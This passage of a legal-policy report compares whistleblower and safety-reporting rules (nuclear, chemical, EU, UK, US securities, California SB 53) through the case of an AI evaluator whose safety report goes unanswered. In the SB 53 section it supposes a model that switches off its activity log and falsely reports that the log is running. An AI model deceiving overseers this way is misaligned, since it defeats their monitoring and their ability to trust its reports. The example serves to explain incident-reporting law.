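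If it can't finish by then, it must send the NRC an interim report by the same date, describing the problem and stating when the evaluation will end. A supplier that doesn't know enough to do the evaluation has five working days to tell its customers so they can do it instead. The maker of a spring, for instance, may not know what would happen in a reactor if the spring broke.

Suppose the company finishes its evaluation on Friday 30 October and concludes that the relays could fail when a reactor needs to shut down. Staff must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days, by 6 November. If that person is told on 6 November, he or she has two days to notify the NRC by fax or telephone, and until 6 December to send a written report. The report must describe the hazard, state how many of the relays are in use and where, and explain how the company will correct the fault.

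The NRC might therefore not hear of the problem until 8 November, 68 days after the engineer recorded it. That is slow if a reactor is in danger. But the company can't keep the regulator uninformed for a year while it asks for more tests, because the interim report is due even if nobody has proved that the hazard is real.

One weakness is that the 60 days start when someone completes the first document identifying the deviation. A manager who discourages engineers from putting problems in writing can delay the start.

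Part 21 backs the duty with personal penalties. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give the required notice faces a civil penalty, which after inflation adjustments can exceed $300,000 for each day of a continuing violation. Wilful violations can also be crimes. The officer may ask someone else to contact the NRC, but he remains responsible. Part 53, a newer set of reactor licensing rules, has the same arrangement. The five-day rule for informing the officer is important because he can't be penalised for knowingly withholding something he never heard about.

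The engineer who found the springs has no personal duty under Part 21 to notify the NRC. The company has to display the rules and its own procedures in a conspicuous place, or at least a notice naming the person who takes reports. People the rules don't cover may still report a suspected defect themselves. The NRC accepts collect calls and will withhold their identities as far as the law allows.

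### The substantial-risk test for chemicals

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They do not have to report if they know that the EPA already has adequate information.

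Under guidance from EPA (2003), whether a company must report a chemical's risk depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For cancer, birth defects, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation, exposure matters relatively little, and it is enough that the chemical is on the market. For most environmental effects, the evidence must also point to significant exposure. A company may not weigh a chemical's economic or social benefits against the risk when deciding whether to report, but it can raise them later, when the agency considers what to do.

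The evidence should reliably link the effect to the chemical, but it need not be conclusive. A company may have to report results from an unfinished study. It may also have to combine two weak signals, such as dizziness among exposed workers and early laboratory results showing damage to the nervous system. It needn't report what the agency already knows, findings that only confirm a well-established effect, or information that comes entirely from published research.

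Under the guidance, "immediately" means within 30 calendar days, half the time that Part 21 allows for an evaluation. Until 2003 the deadline was 15 working days. In an emergency, such as a spill that seriously threatens people's lives, the person must telephone as soon as they know of it.

EPA can publicly release health and safety information from a Section 8(e) notice even if the company has marked it confidential, but the law protects details of how the company makes the chemical.

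### When an internal report discharges the duty

The chemical rules apply to more junior staff than the nuclear rules do. Under the guidance, a company has obtained information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has, so the directors can't use as a defence that a chemist never told them. The chemist also has her own duty to report.

A company can relieve its staff of the duty to report directly to EPA if it sets up, publicises and actually uses a procedure that meets four conditions. The procedure must:

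1. specify what information employees have to submit;
2. explain how to prepare a report and which company official should receive it;
3. note the federal penalties for failing to report; and
4. ensure that the employee promptly learns in writing what the company decided, including whether it reported to EPA and, if it didn't, that she has a protected right to do so herself.

An employee who reports through such a procedure has met her duty, even if the company wrongly withholds the information from EPA. Without such a procedure, telling her manager isn't enough, and she remains responsible until EPA has received the information. The officials in charge of the company's reporting are personally liable either way, and EPA's *Reporting Requirements* warns that this liability can be criminal.

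Once the company rejects her report, then, the chemist may go to EPA but has no legal duty to. There are good reasons to end her duty there. The company may be right, as the evaluator's manager may be, and a legal duty to go over her employer's head would be a heavy burden for a junior employee. A specialist can also check whether EPA already has the information. The main objection is that her duty ends even when the company is wrong to reject her report. On De George's or Davis's view, she may still have a moral duty to go further, but EPA couldn't penalise her for staying silent.

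A written notice of this kind would end the evaluator's uncertainty about what happened to her report. It also makes management commit to a decision, and a manager who has to write "we decided not to report this, and you may" will probably think harder than one who can leave an email unanswered. But the guidance requires only prompt notice, sets no fixed number of days, and doesn't explicitly require the company to give its reasons.

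The employee's duty has a weaker legal basis than the company's. EPA acknowledges that its guidance, unlike section 8(e), is not binding. The statute covers a person who "manufactures, processes, or distributes" a chemical, and a court might decide that this means the company and not the chemist in its laboratory. EPA's interpretation has carried less weight in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

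### When the company decides not to report

The codes and statutes differ most once someone in the company has looked at a concern and decided to keep it inside.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Deadline | If the company decides not to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE code | The individual engineer | Someone overrules her judgment and endangers life or property | None | She must notify an appropriate authority herself |
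| ACM code | The individual professional | Signs of system risks that might cause harm | None | Reporting out "may be necessary" |
| IEEE code | The individual member | Factors that might endanger the public or environment | "Promptly" | No specific rule |
| Part 21 (nuclear) | Directors and responsible officers; the company must evaluate deviations | Information reasonably indicating a defect or violation that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate or send an interim report; 5 working days to inform an officer; then 2 days for first notice and 30 for a written report | It must keep its evaluation for at least five years, and the NRC can inspect it |
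| Section 8(e) (chemicals) | The company, its responsible officials and, according to EPA, employees who understand the information | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days, or at once in an emergency | Under a proper procedure, the employee gets written notice of the decision and of her right to go to EPA |

The NSPE code lets an individual engineer override her employer's decision, but it has no legal force of its own. The two statutes carry penalties but leave the first decision to the company, so there must be a way to expose a wrong decision. Part 21 relies on records and inspectors, which works in an industry that the regulator visits regularly. Section 8(e) relies more on the employee, who may have strong reasons to keep quiet after her employer has told her in writing that there is nothing to report.

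### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA stays in the human body for years. Nakayama (2005), then EPA's head of enforcement, set out the government's case against the company in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*.

In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA, a chemical it supplied to DuPont, might cause birth defects in rats, although later studies couldn't reproduce the result. DuPont had the blood of eight pregnant employees tested. One woman had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and her baby's umbilical cord blood had 0.055, so the chemical had passed from mother to child. The next year, DuPont sent data to the EPA showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but didn't send the human results.

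DuPont also found PFOA in local drinking water from 1984 onwards. In a 1988 memo, an employee listed a sample of 2.2 parts per billion, apparently from his own home. In June 1991 the company set an internal limit of 1 part per billion for drinking water, and that August it measured 3.9 at a household tap.

In January 2000, a DuPont lawyer wrote to another company that DuPont had reviewed whether section 8(e) required it to report PFOA in the environment and concluded that it didn't. One of her reasons was that DuPont had told EPA's waste programme in 1990 about PFOA in the public wells. EPA called the 1990 statement misleading because it gave the impression that the leak was over and that DuPont was buying up the contaminated area. The statement hadn't mentioned that water in people's homes exceeded the company's own limit.

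Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over the water, obtained the documents through the lawsuit and sent them to EPA in March 2001, so the agency learned of the 1981 blood tests almost 20 years late. If DuPont had a proper internal procedure, the employees who collected the data may have met their own reporting duties years earlier by reporting it internally.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. According to EPA (2005), it was the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law, and seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e). DuPont admitted no liability, as the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* noted.

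The maximum penalty was far higher. For the blood tests alone, Nakayama counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500, or about $183.8 million. But he thought a judge might cut that to $6.1 million by rejecting daily penalties at the full rate, or to $16.6 million by applying a five-year time limit. DuPont was also ready to argue that the human data only confirmed what the rat studies had shown.

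The drinking water count was even weaker, and EPA was partly to blame. In 1991 the agency offered companies limited penalties if they searched their files for unreported data, and by 1996 it had settled with 123 of them. During the programme, it suspended part of its guidance on environmental contamination. The judge in the DuPont case said she found the resulting documents very hard to understand, so Nakayama feared that this count might bring in no money.

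The whole $10.25 million penalty comes to about $1,400 for each of the 7,204 days that DuPont withheld the blood tests, which was little for a company of its size to pay for the delay. Reporting itself would have taken little work, since EPA estimates that a first notice takes an average of 27 hours to prepare. Companies have reason to fear the regulation and lawsuits that may follow a report, and the penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh those. Still, the DuPont penalty was more than ten times EPA's previous record under section 8(e), and Nakayama reported that companies had sent in significantly more risk information since the agency filed its first complaint in 2004.

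It is hard to know what earlier disclosure would have changed. EPA claimed only that it might have studied the chemical's effects sooner. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, a 2002 order required DuPont to provide clean water only where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion, far above any level found in the household tests. By 2006, as the science developed, the agency had lowered the threshold to 0.5 parts per billion, which the water from every tested tap would have exceeded.

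## When does whistleblower law let an employee go outside after an unanswered report?

General whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff for certain disclosures. Unlike the engineering codes and the chemical rules, they seldom require anyone to report. In the EU, the employer must answer a report within a fixed time, but staff can go to an authority without waiting. In Britain, a tribunal decides afterwards whether going outside was reasonable. US securities law lets employees go to a regulator without waiting, but it protects them only if they report fraud or a breach of securities rules.

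### The European deadlines

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. Private companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If a company never acknowledges the report, the three months start when the seven days end.

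Feedback means telling the employee what the company has done or plans to do, and why. A company that investigates a concern and rejects it must therefore give her its reasons.

Suppose the AI evaluator works in Paris and reports her concern through her company's formal channel on 7 September 2026. The company must acknowledge the report by 14 September and give feedback by 14 December. If it has not replied by 28 September, it has missed the first deadline but has eleven weeks left before the second. If she only emailed her head of department, the company may not have missed any deadline, because the deadlines apply to reports made through the formal channel.

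She doesn't have to wait for either date, because Article 10 lets her go straight to an authority. Member states must encourage staff to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. But legal protection here doesn't require her to exhaust internal channels first, as De George does. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge her report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.

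The Directive protects an employee who had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within its scope, even if she turns out to be wrong. If she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove otherwise. She doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and no contract can waive these rights. The Directive also covers contractors and former staff, so it could protect a tester at an outside evaluation firm, whereas SB 53 would not.

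### Going public under Article 15

Going to a newspaper is much harder. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for AI insiders, describe the ordinary route as open to someone who has reported internally or externally without an adequate response. The Directive's own wording is stricter, so an unanswered internal report isn't enough. This route is open only if the employee has reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in the time allowed.

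If the evaluator goes to the authority on 28 September, it has until about 28 December to respond, or until late March 2027 in a justified case. She can skip this wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage; or
- reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation, or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

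Deaths from a biological weapon would be irreversible, but the company could argue that a model only its own engineers use is not an imminent danger to anyone. She would have a better case if the company planned to release the model next week, or if someone had stolen a copy. A court would judge this only after she had gone to the press and could no longer take the disclosure back.

A reasoned rejection is also a problem for her, because the ordinary route is open only if appropriate action wasn't taken. According to the Directive's preamble, courts should judge whether action was appropriate by objective criteria, including whether the authority checked the allegation and tried to end any breach. If the authority investigates properly and finds no breach, the law probably won't protect her just because she still disagrees.

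### Breaches of the AI Act

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, nuclear safety and data protection. The EU's AI Act of 2024 was not on the list, but Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had warned that people who reported breaches of the Act before then would not automatically be protected, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

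Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the most advanced models lacks the adequate cybersecurity the Act requires. Developers must also assess and reduce the serious risks such models pose, so an employee can report a failure to do that.

She can report to a national authority or to the Commission's AI Office, and the Directive protects her on the same terms in either case. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. She has to use that form if she wants to stay anonymous, because the AI Office's two other complaint routes require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

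An evaluator in San Francisco could probably use the tool too, since the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes it as open to anyone who learned of a breach through work. However, Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects only people whose working relationship falls under EU law. She could report in confidence, but she couldn't rely on the Directive if her employer found out and dismissed her.

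### A danger that breaks no rule

Article 87 helps an employee only if there is a breach to report. The Directive covers acts that are unlawful or that defeat the purpose of a rule, but not danger as such. If a developer has assessed a model's risks, added the safeguards it considers adequate and documented its reasoning, an employee who still sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may be right and yet have no infringement to report.

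Protection is harder to establish when a model is used only internally. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from internal deployment. The evaluator could reply that engineers use her company's model to write code for products the company sells, which is more than research. If the company were keeping the model internal to avoid the Act's duties, she could also argue that this defeats the Act's purpose. Both arguments are plausible, but the law on this point is untested, and she would risk her job by relying on them.

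Her protection may also depend on which country she works in. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* found in April 2026 that all 27 EU member states had passed whistleblower laws but none fully complied with the Directive. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, only four had met the 2021 deadline. Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Court Fines for Whistleblowing Law Delay* reports that in March 2025 the EU's top court fined five of the late states a total of nearly €40 million, most of it owed by Germany.

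Article 87 of the AI Act applies without national legislation because the Act is a regulation, but the whistleblower protections it refers to are in a directive, which depends on national legislation. Koivula and Koch expected some states to lag in adding the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. In one of those states, an employee would have to argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, and no court seems to have decided whether it does.

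Germany published its law implementing the AI Act only on 28 July 2026. The law makes the Federal Network Agency the central office for complaints about breaches of the Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The government's draft also amended the German whistleblower statute to implement Article 87. Koivula and Koch found in 2025 that Ireland, where several American developers have their European headquarters, had not yet designated an authority to receive disclosures about AI. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office, could take them instead.

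### The British tiers

Britain's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added whistleblowing rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. They cover information that a worker reasonably believes tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must also reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. Because danger is enough by itself, an evaluator in London could report her model's dangerous capabilities without identifying a law her company has broken.

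The danger has to exist already or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about breaches of legal obligations, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A 10% chance of mass death can still meet that standard, because the Act requires only that people are likely to be *endangered*, and a risk that large endangers them whether or not anyone dies.

Once the information qualifies, the conditions become stricter as the disclosure moves further from the employer.

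A worker can report a concern to her employer without meeting any further condition. If the employer has authorised a procedure for reporting to someone else, such as an outside hotline, a report made that way counts as a report to the employer. She can also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice.

A worker can report to a **prescribed person**, which is a regulator or other body on a government list. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that her information is substantially true, but she needn't have told her employer first. The original Act also required good faith. Parliament removed this condition in 2013, and bad faith now only reduces her compensation.

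The list of prescribed persons doesn't appear to include any specialist AI body, not even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The Information Commissioner covers data protection, and Ofcom covers online safety. The closest match for a weapons danger may be the Health and Safety Executive, because its entry includes risks to the public from people's activities at work. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons for any matter on the list.

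A worker can disclose to anyone else, even a newspaper, if she reasonably believes her information is substantially true, she isn't acting for personal gain, and the disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also either have already told her employer or a prescribed person, or reasonably fear retaliation for telling them, or, if there is no prescribed person, reasonably expect her employer to conceal the evidence.

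Here the Act deals directly with the unanswered report, but it sets no deadline. The evaluator meets the condition of an earlier report as soon as she tells her employer. A tribunal would then consider how serious the danger is, whom she told outside the company, whether she followed the company's procedure, and what the company did or could reasonably have been expected to do. Three weeks might be too short a wait if a test result is disputed, but far too long if a model has been stolen. Telling the AI Security Institute in confidence would be easier to justify than telling a newspaper.

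In *Kay v Northumbria Healthcare* (2001), a nurse who managed a ward for elderly patients complained about a shortage of beds, and his managers told him they had no money. When things got worse, he wrote a satirical open letter to the prime minister in the local newspaper, and the hospital trust disciplined him. A tribunal ruled that the Act protected the letter, partly because he could no longer expect his earlier complaint to lead to action. The Act can therefore sometimes protect an employee who goes public even after the employer has replied.

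If the failure is exceptionally serious, an employee needn't have told anyone first. She must still reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, not be acting for gain, and choose a reasonable recipient. A model that can help people build a biological weapon could be serious enough, though a tribunal may ask why she couldn't have gone to a regulator.

The Act makes a confidentiality agreement void to the extent that it would prevent any of these disclosures. But the evaluator finds out whether her disclosure was reasonable only when she sues, probably after losing her job.

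### Sarbanes-Oxley and the listed company

US law has no comparable general rule for private employers. The most relevant federal protections come from securities law and depend on what the employee reports. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies mainly to listed companies and their subsidiaries. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or of federal law on fraud against shareholders.

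She may report to her supervisor, someone in the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and she needn't wait for an internal report to fail before going outside. If the company punishes her for reporting, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win reinstatement and back pay. The Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that she needn't prove a retaliatory motive, only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her.

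Section 806 doesn't list the press among the recipients of protected reports. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had dismissed two of its auditors after they told a newspaper about weaknesses in the company's controls over its accounts. A federal appeals court held that section 806 didn't protect them, even though it covers the kind of concerns they raised. Unlike the British and European rules, section 806 has no exception for emergencies.

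### Dodd-Frank and the 120 days

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money. An employee whose information leads to SEC sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects, and one who suffers retaliation can recover double back pay. The act also covers private companies, because they too sell shares to investors and can defraud them.

Dodd-Frank protects an employee as a whistleblower only if she reports to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank didn't protect him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

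Under this ruling, employees who wait for an answer before going to the SEC are at a disadvantage. If a company dismisses an employee in the fourth week of her wait, writing to the SEC in the fifth won't give her Dodd-Frank's protection against that dismissal, though she may still be protected by Sarbanes-Oxley if the company is listed. A cautious employee with evidence of fraud therefore has a reason to tell the SEC at the same time as her manager, contrary to De George's conditions.

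The SEC's award rules do make some people wait. Compliance staff, internal auditors, outside accountants, and officers and directors who learn of a problem from others usually can't claim an award for information they obtained in those roles until 120 days after they gave it to their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. For a compliance officer who reports internally on 7 September 2026, the wait ends on 5 January 2027. It ends sooner if she reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

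The wait affects only awards, so a compliance officer who goes to the SEC on the first day is still protected from retaliation. The wait exists because a company's own detection system would work badly if the people running it could profit by bypassing it. It is unclear whether an AI evaluator counts as compliance staff. She tests models, but if the law requires those tests, her company could argue that compliance is her main job.

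A different 120-day rule can help other employees. If they report internally and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats their information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. They can give the company about four months to respond without losing their place to someone who reports in the meantime, but they lack Dodd-Frank's protection while they wait.

### Which developers are listed

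Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which Moran calls a "rocket-and-AI company" in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), listed in June 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI appears to have still been private then.

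Anthropic's staff gained direct protection under section 806 when the company registered its shares for the listing. They can now also use the confidential channel for accounting complaints that a listed company's audit committee must provide. OpenAI's staff can still report investor fraud to the SEC under Dodd-Frank. An SEC rule also bars any company, listed or not, from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation.

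A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to sue as shareholders over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance public benefit against profit. Before listing, they need a 2% stake to sue. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, so that stake would have cost about $22 billion. Now about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million, can be enough. But shareholders can't easily replace the board, because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors.

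The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An employee who sells because she knows of an undisclosed safety failure may be committing insider trading. The law treats revealing the failure in order to expose it differently. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former officer of an insurance company told a financial analyst that the company was fraudulent, and the analyst's clients sold their shares. The Supreme Court found no violation by the analyst, because the officer had gained nothing and wanted to expose the fraud.

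### Turning a danger into a misstatement

The evaluator did not mention fraud in her report, so section 806 may not cover it even at a listed company. To bring the report within securities law, she normally has to identify something the company told investors and explain why it was false or misleading.

Suppose the company's annual report says the company applies the safeguards in its framework to every model that crosses a threshold. The employee can write that the model crossed the threshold on 1 September, that nobody added the safeguard, and that the statement to investors is therefore false. The facts are the same, but this version describes possible securities fraud. She should include it in her first internal report, because section 806 protects only what she reported before the company punished her.

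General promises are less useful. On the day Anthropic listed, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as necessary to have confidence in their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If an insider at a company that makes such a promise thinks it released a model too early, she is disputing its judgment about how much confidence is enough. Courts often treat such promises as opinion or as too vague for investors to rely on.

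In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence violates the main rule against misleading statements to investors only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Staff at a developer that tells investors nothing about its internal models may therefore have less to report than staff at one that describes its safeguards in detail.

The false statement must also be material to investors. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A 10% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $50 billion. By that measure, the evaluator's concern could easily be material, even though the $1 million fine under SB 53 would not be. But her colleagues' disagreement matters, because she has to show that her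 belief was reasonable.

In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a company that ran drug trials said it had dismissed them for reporting that colleagues falsified trial data. The Labor Department's review board let their claims proceed and held that employees needn't prove every element of fraud or show that it harmed shareholders. An evaluator who finds that someone has altered test results to win a customer could make the same argument, since using email to cheat a customer out of money can be wire fraud.

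The SEC has also treated a failure to pass on staff complaints as a securities problem. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million, partly to settle charges that it lacked an adequate system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and deciding whether investors needed to know. One commissioner objected that this stretched the SEC's rules too far, and later commissioners may agree with her. But on the same theory, a listed developer that leaves safety reports unanswered could be breaking SEC rules even if every report is mistaken.

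State law can make this translation unnecessary. California protects employees who tell a superior or a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework, so the evaluator could report the missing safeguard itself as the violation.

If she relies on securities law alone, the remedy may not address the danger, because the company could correct the misstatement by deleting a sentence from its next annual report while its engineers keep using the model.

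## What do AI safety laws require of developers and allow their employees?

If the AI evaluator works in California, she can report the missing safeguard to the state without describing it as fraud. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and protects some employees who report a danger, even if the company has broken no rule. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have laws on frontier models, and Congress has been considering two bills. Nearly all the duties in these laws apply to companies. Employees get protection at most, and under SB 53 that protection depends on their job and how many people the danger could kill.

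### What SB 53 requires of the company

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on *large* frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards, so a company can limit what it must comply with by promising less. It can also change its promises, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

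When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty begins when the developer makes the model available to others, so it doesn't cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Suppose an executive tells a conference that the company keeps every dangerous model behind strict access controls. If he has read the evaluator's report to the contrary, the company will struggle to use the exemption. If the report is still with the evaluator's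 department head, the company can argue that he spoke in good faith, although perhaps he should have checked before speaking.

Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

### Dangers that are not yet incidents

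Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury (weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does);
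- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury; or
- a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The evaluator's test result is not an incident under SB 53, so her company has no duty to report it as one. Theft of the model isn't an incident either until someone is hurt, so SB 53 by itself wouldn't require the company to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights. The 24-hour deadline doesn't change this, because it also applies only after an incident.

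Unlike the other rules, the rule on deception doesn't require harm. Suppose an engineer finds on 1 October that a model he was using to write code has switched off its activity log and produced a false message that the log was still running. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it by 16 October. If the same thing happens in a test designed to elicit deception, the company does not have to report it, although the test may predict the model's later behavior just as well.

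The state may also learn of a danger from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. If the evaluator's company sent a summary on 31 August and she finished her test on 7 September, the state might hear nothing until the end of November, and would then receive only a summary.

The nuclear and chemical rules make companies report certain dangers before anyone is hurt, but SB 53 places no equivalent duty on a company or employee who knows of a specific danger from a model.

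One argument for waiting is that her test produces many false alarms. If a state office received all of them from every developer, it would need specialists to sort them, and California may not have enough yet. LawAI argues that the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General need expert help to evaluate reports, and that the office has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing. But even with expert help, the office can't do much if it learns of a weapons risk only after an attack.

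### Who may report, and to whom

California's older, general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53. SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken, but only if they are covered employees, whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess whether models could cause a catastrophe. The engineer who uses the model to write code probably isn't, even if he sees the same result. Coverage is unclear for many employees whose work falls between these two. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, and that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security. A narrow reading would include only safety team members who deal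 with catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The Act's definition of a critical safety incident for employees includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, but its definition for the company's reporting duty does not. The security engineer's responsibility for preventing such a theft could therefore make her a covered employee, even though her employer wouldn't have to report the theft.

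A covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the phrase may not include members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list, although it receives the company's own reports. An employee reporting a violation of law can go to any government agency, because the general statute protects those reports.

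The Attorney General can pass a report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. This may matter a lot to the evaluator, because she would be protected for telling the Attorney General, who might have no power to act. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the kind of risk she would report.

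If the authority she reports to does nothing, an employee has few protected options left under SB 53. She can try a federal authority, but the law doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower rules and the British Act both make some allowance for an employee whose report to an authority isn't acted on, but SB 53 doesn't.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual anonymised report on disclosures from covered employees, which should provide the first official figures on how employees use these rights. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a similar annual, anonymised report on incidents.

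### The anonymous channel and its limits

SB 53 addresses unanswered reports most directly by requiring large developers to run an internal reporting channel. If the evaluator had used this channel instead of writing to her department head, she would have received monthly updates, and the board would have seen her concern by the end of the quarter.

The Act sets no deadline for a decision, whereas the EU Directive requires feedback within three months. A company could arguably comply with the Act by telling an employee every month for a year that her concern is "still under investigation". The Act also does not require the company to explain why it rejected a concern.

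LawAI raises further problems with SB 53. The Act requires a "reasonable" process without defining one, so a company might put its own lawyers, or an executive who could be the subject of a report, in charge of the channel. It doesn't expressly forbid a company from working out who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy when only a few people saw the test result. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* to believe it. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismisses her.

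If she does have reasonable cause, she only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. She can also recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

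The state's penalty for retaliation deters companies much less than the employee's own lawsuit does, but the lawsuit depends on her being willing to sue. SB 53 leaves in place California's existing maximum of $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections. That is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a company a large developer, and a hundredth of the $1 million maximum fine for a company that breaks its own safety framework.

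### A broken promise, a smaller danger and a contractor's finding

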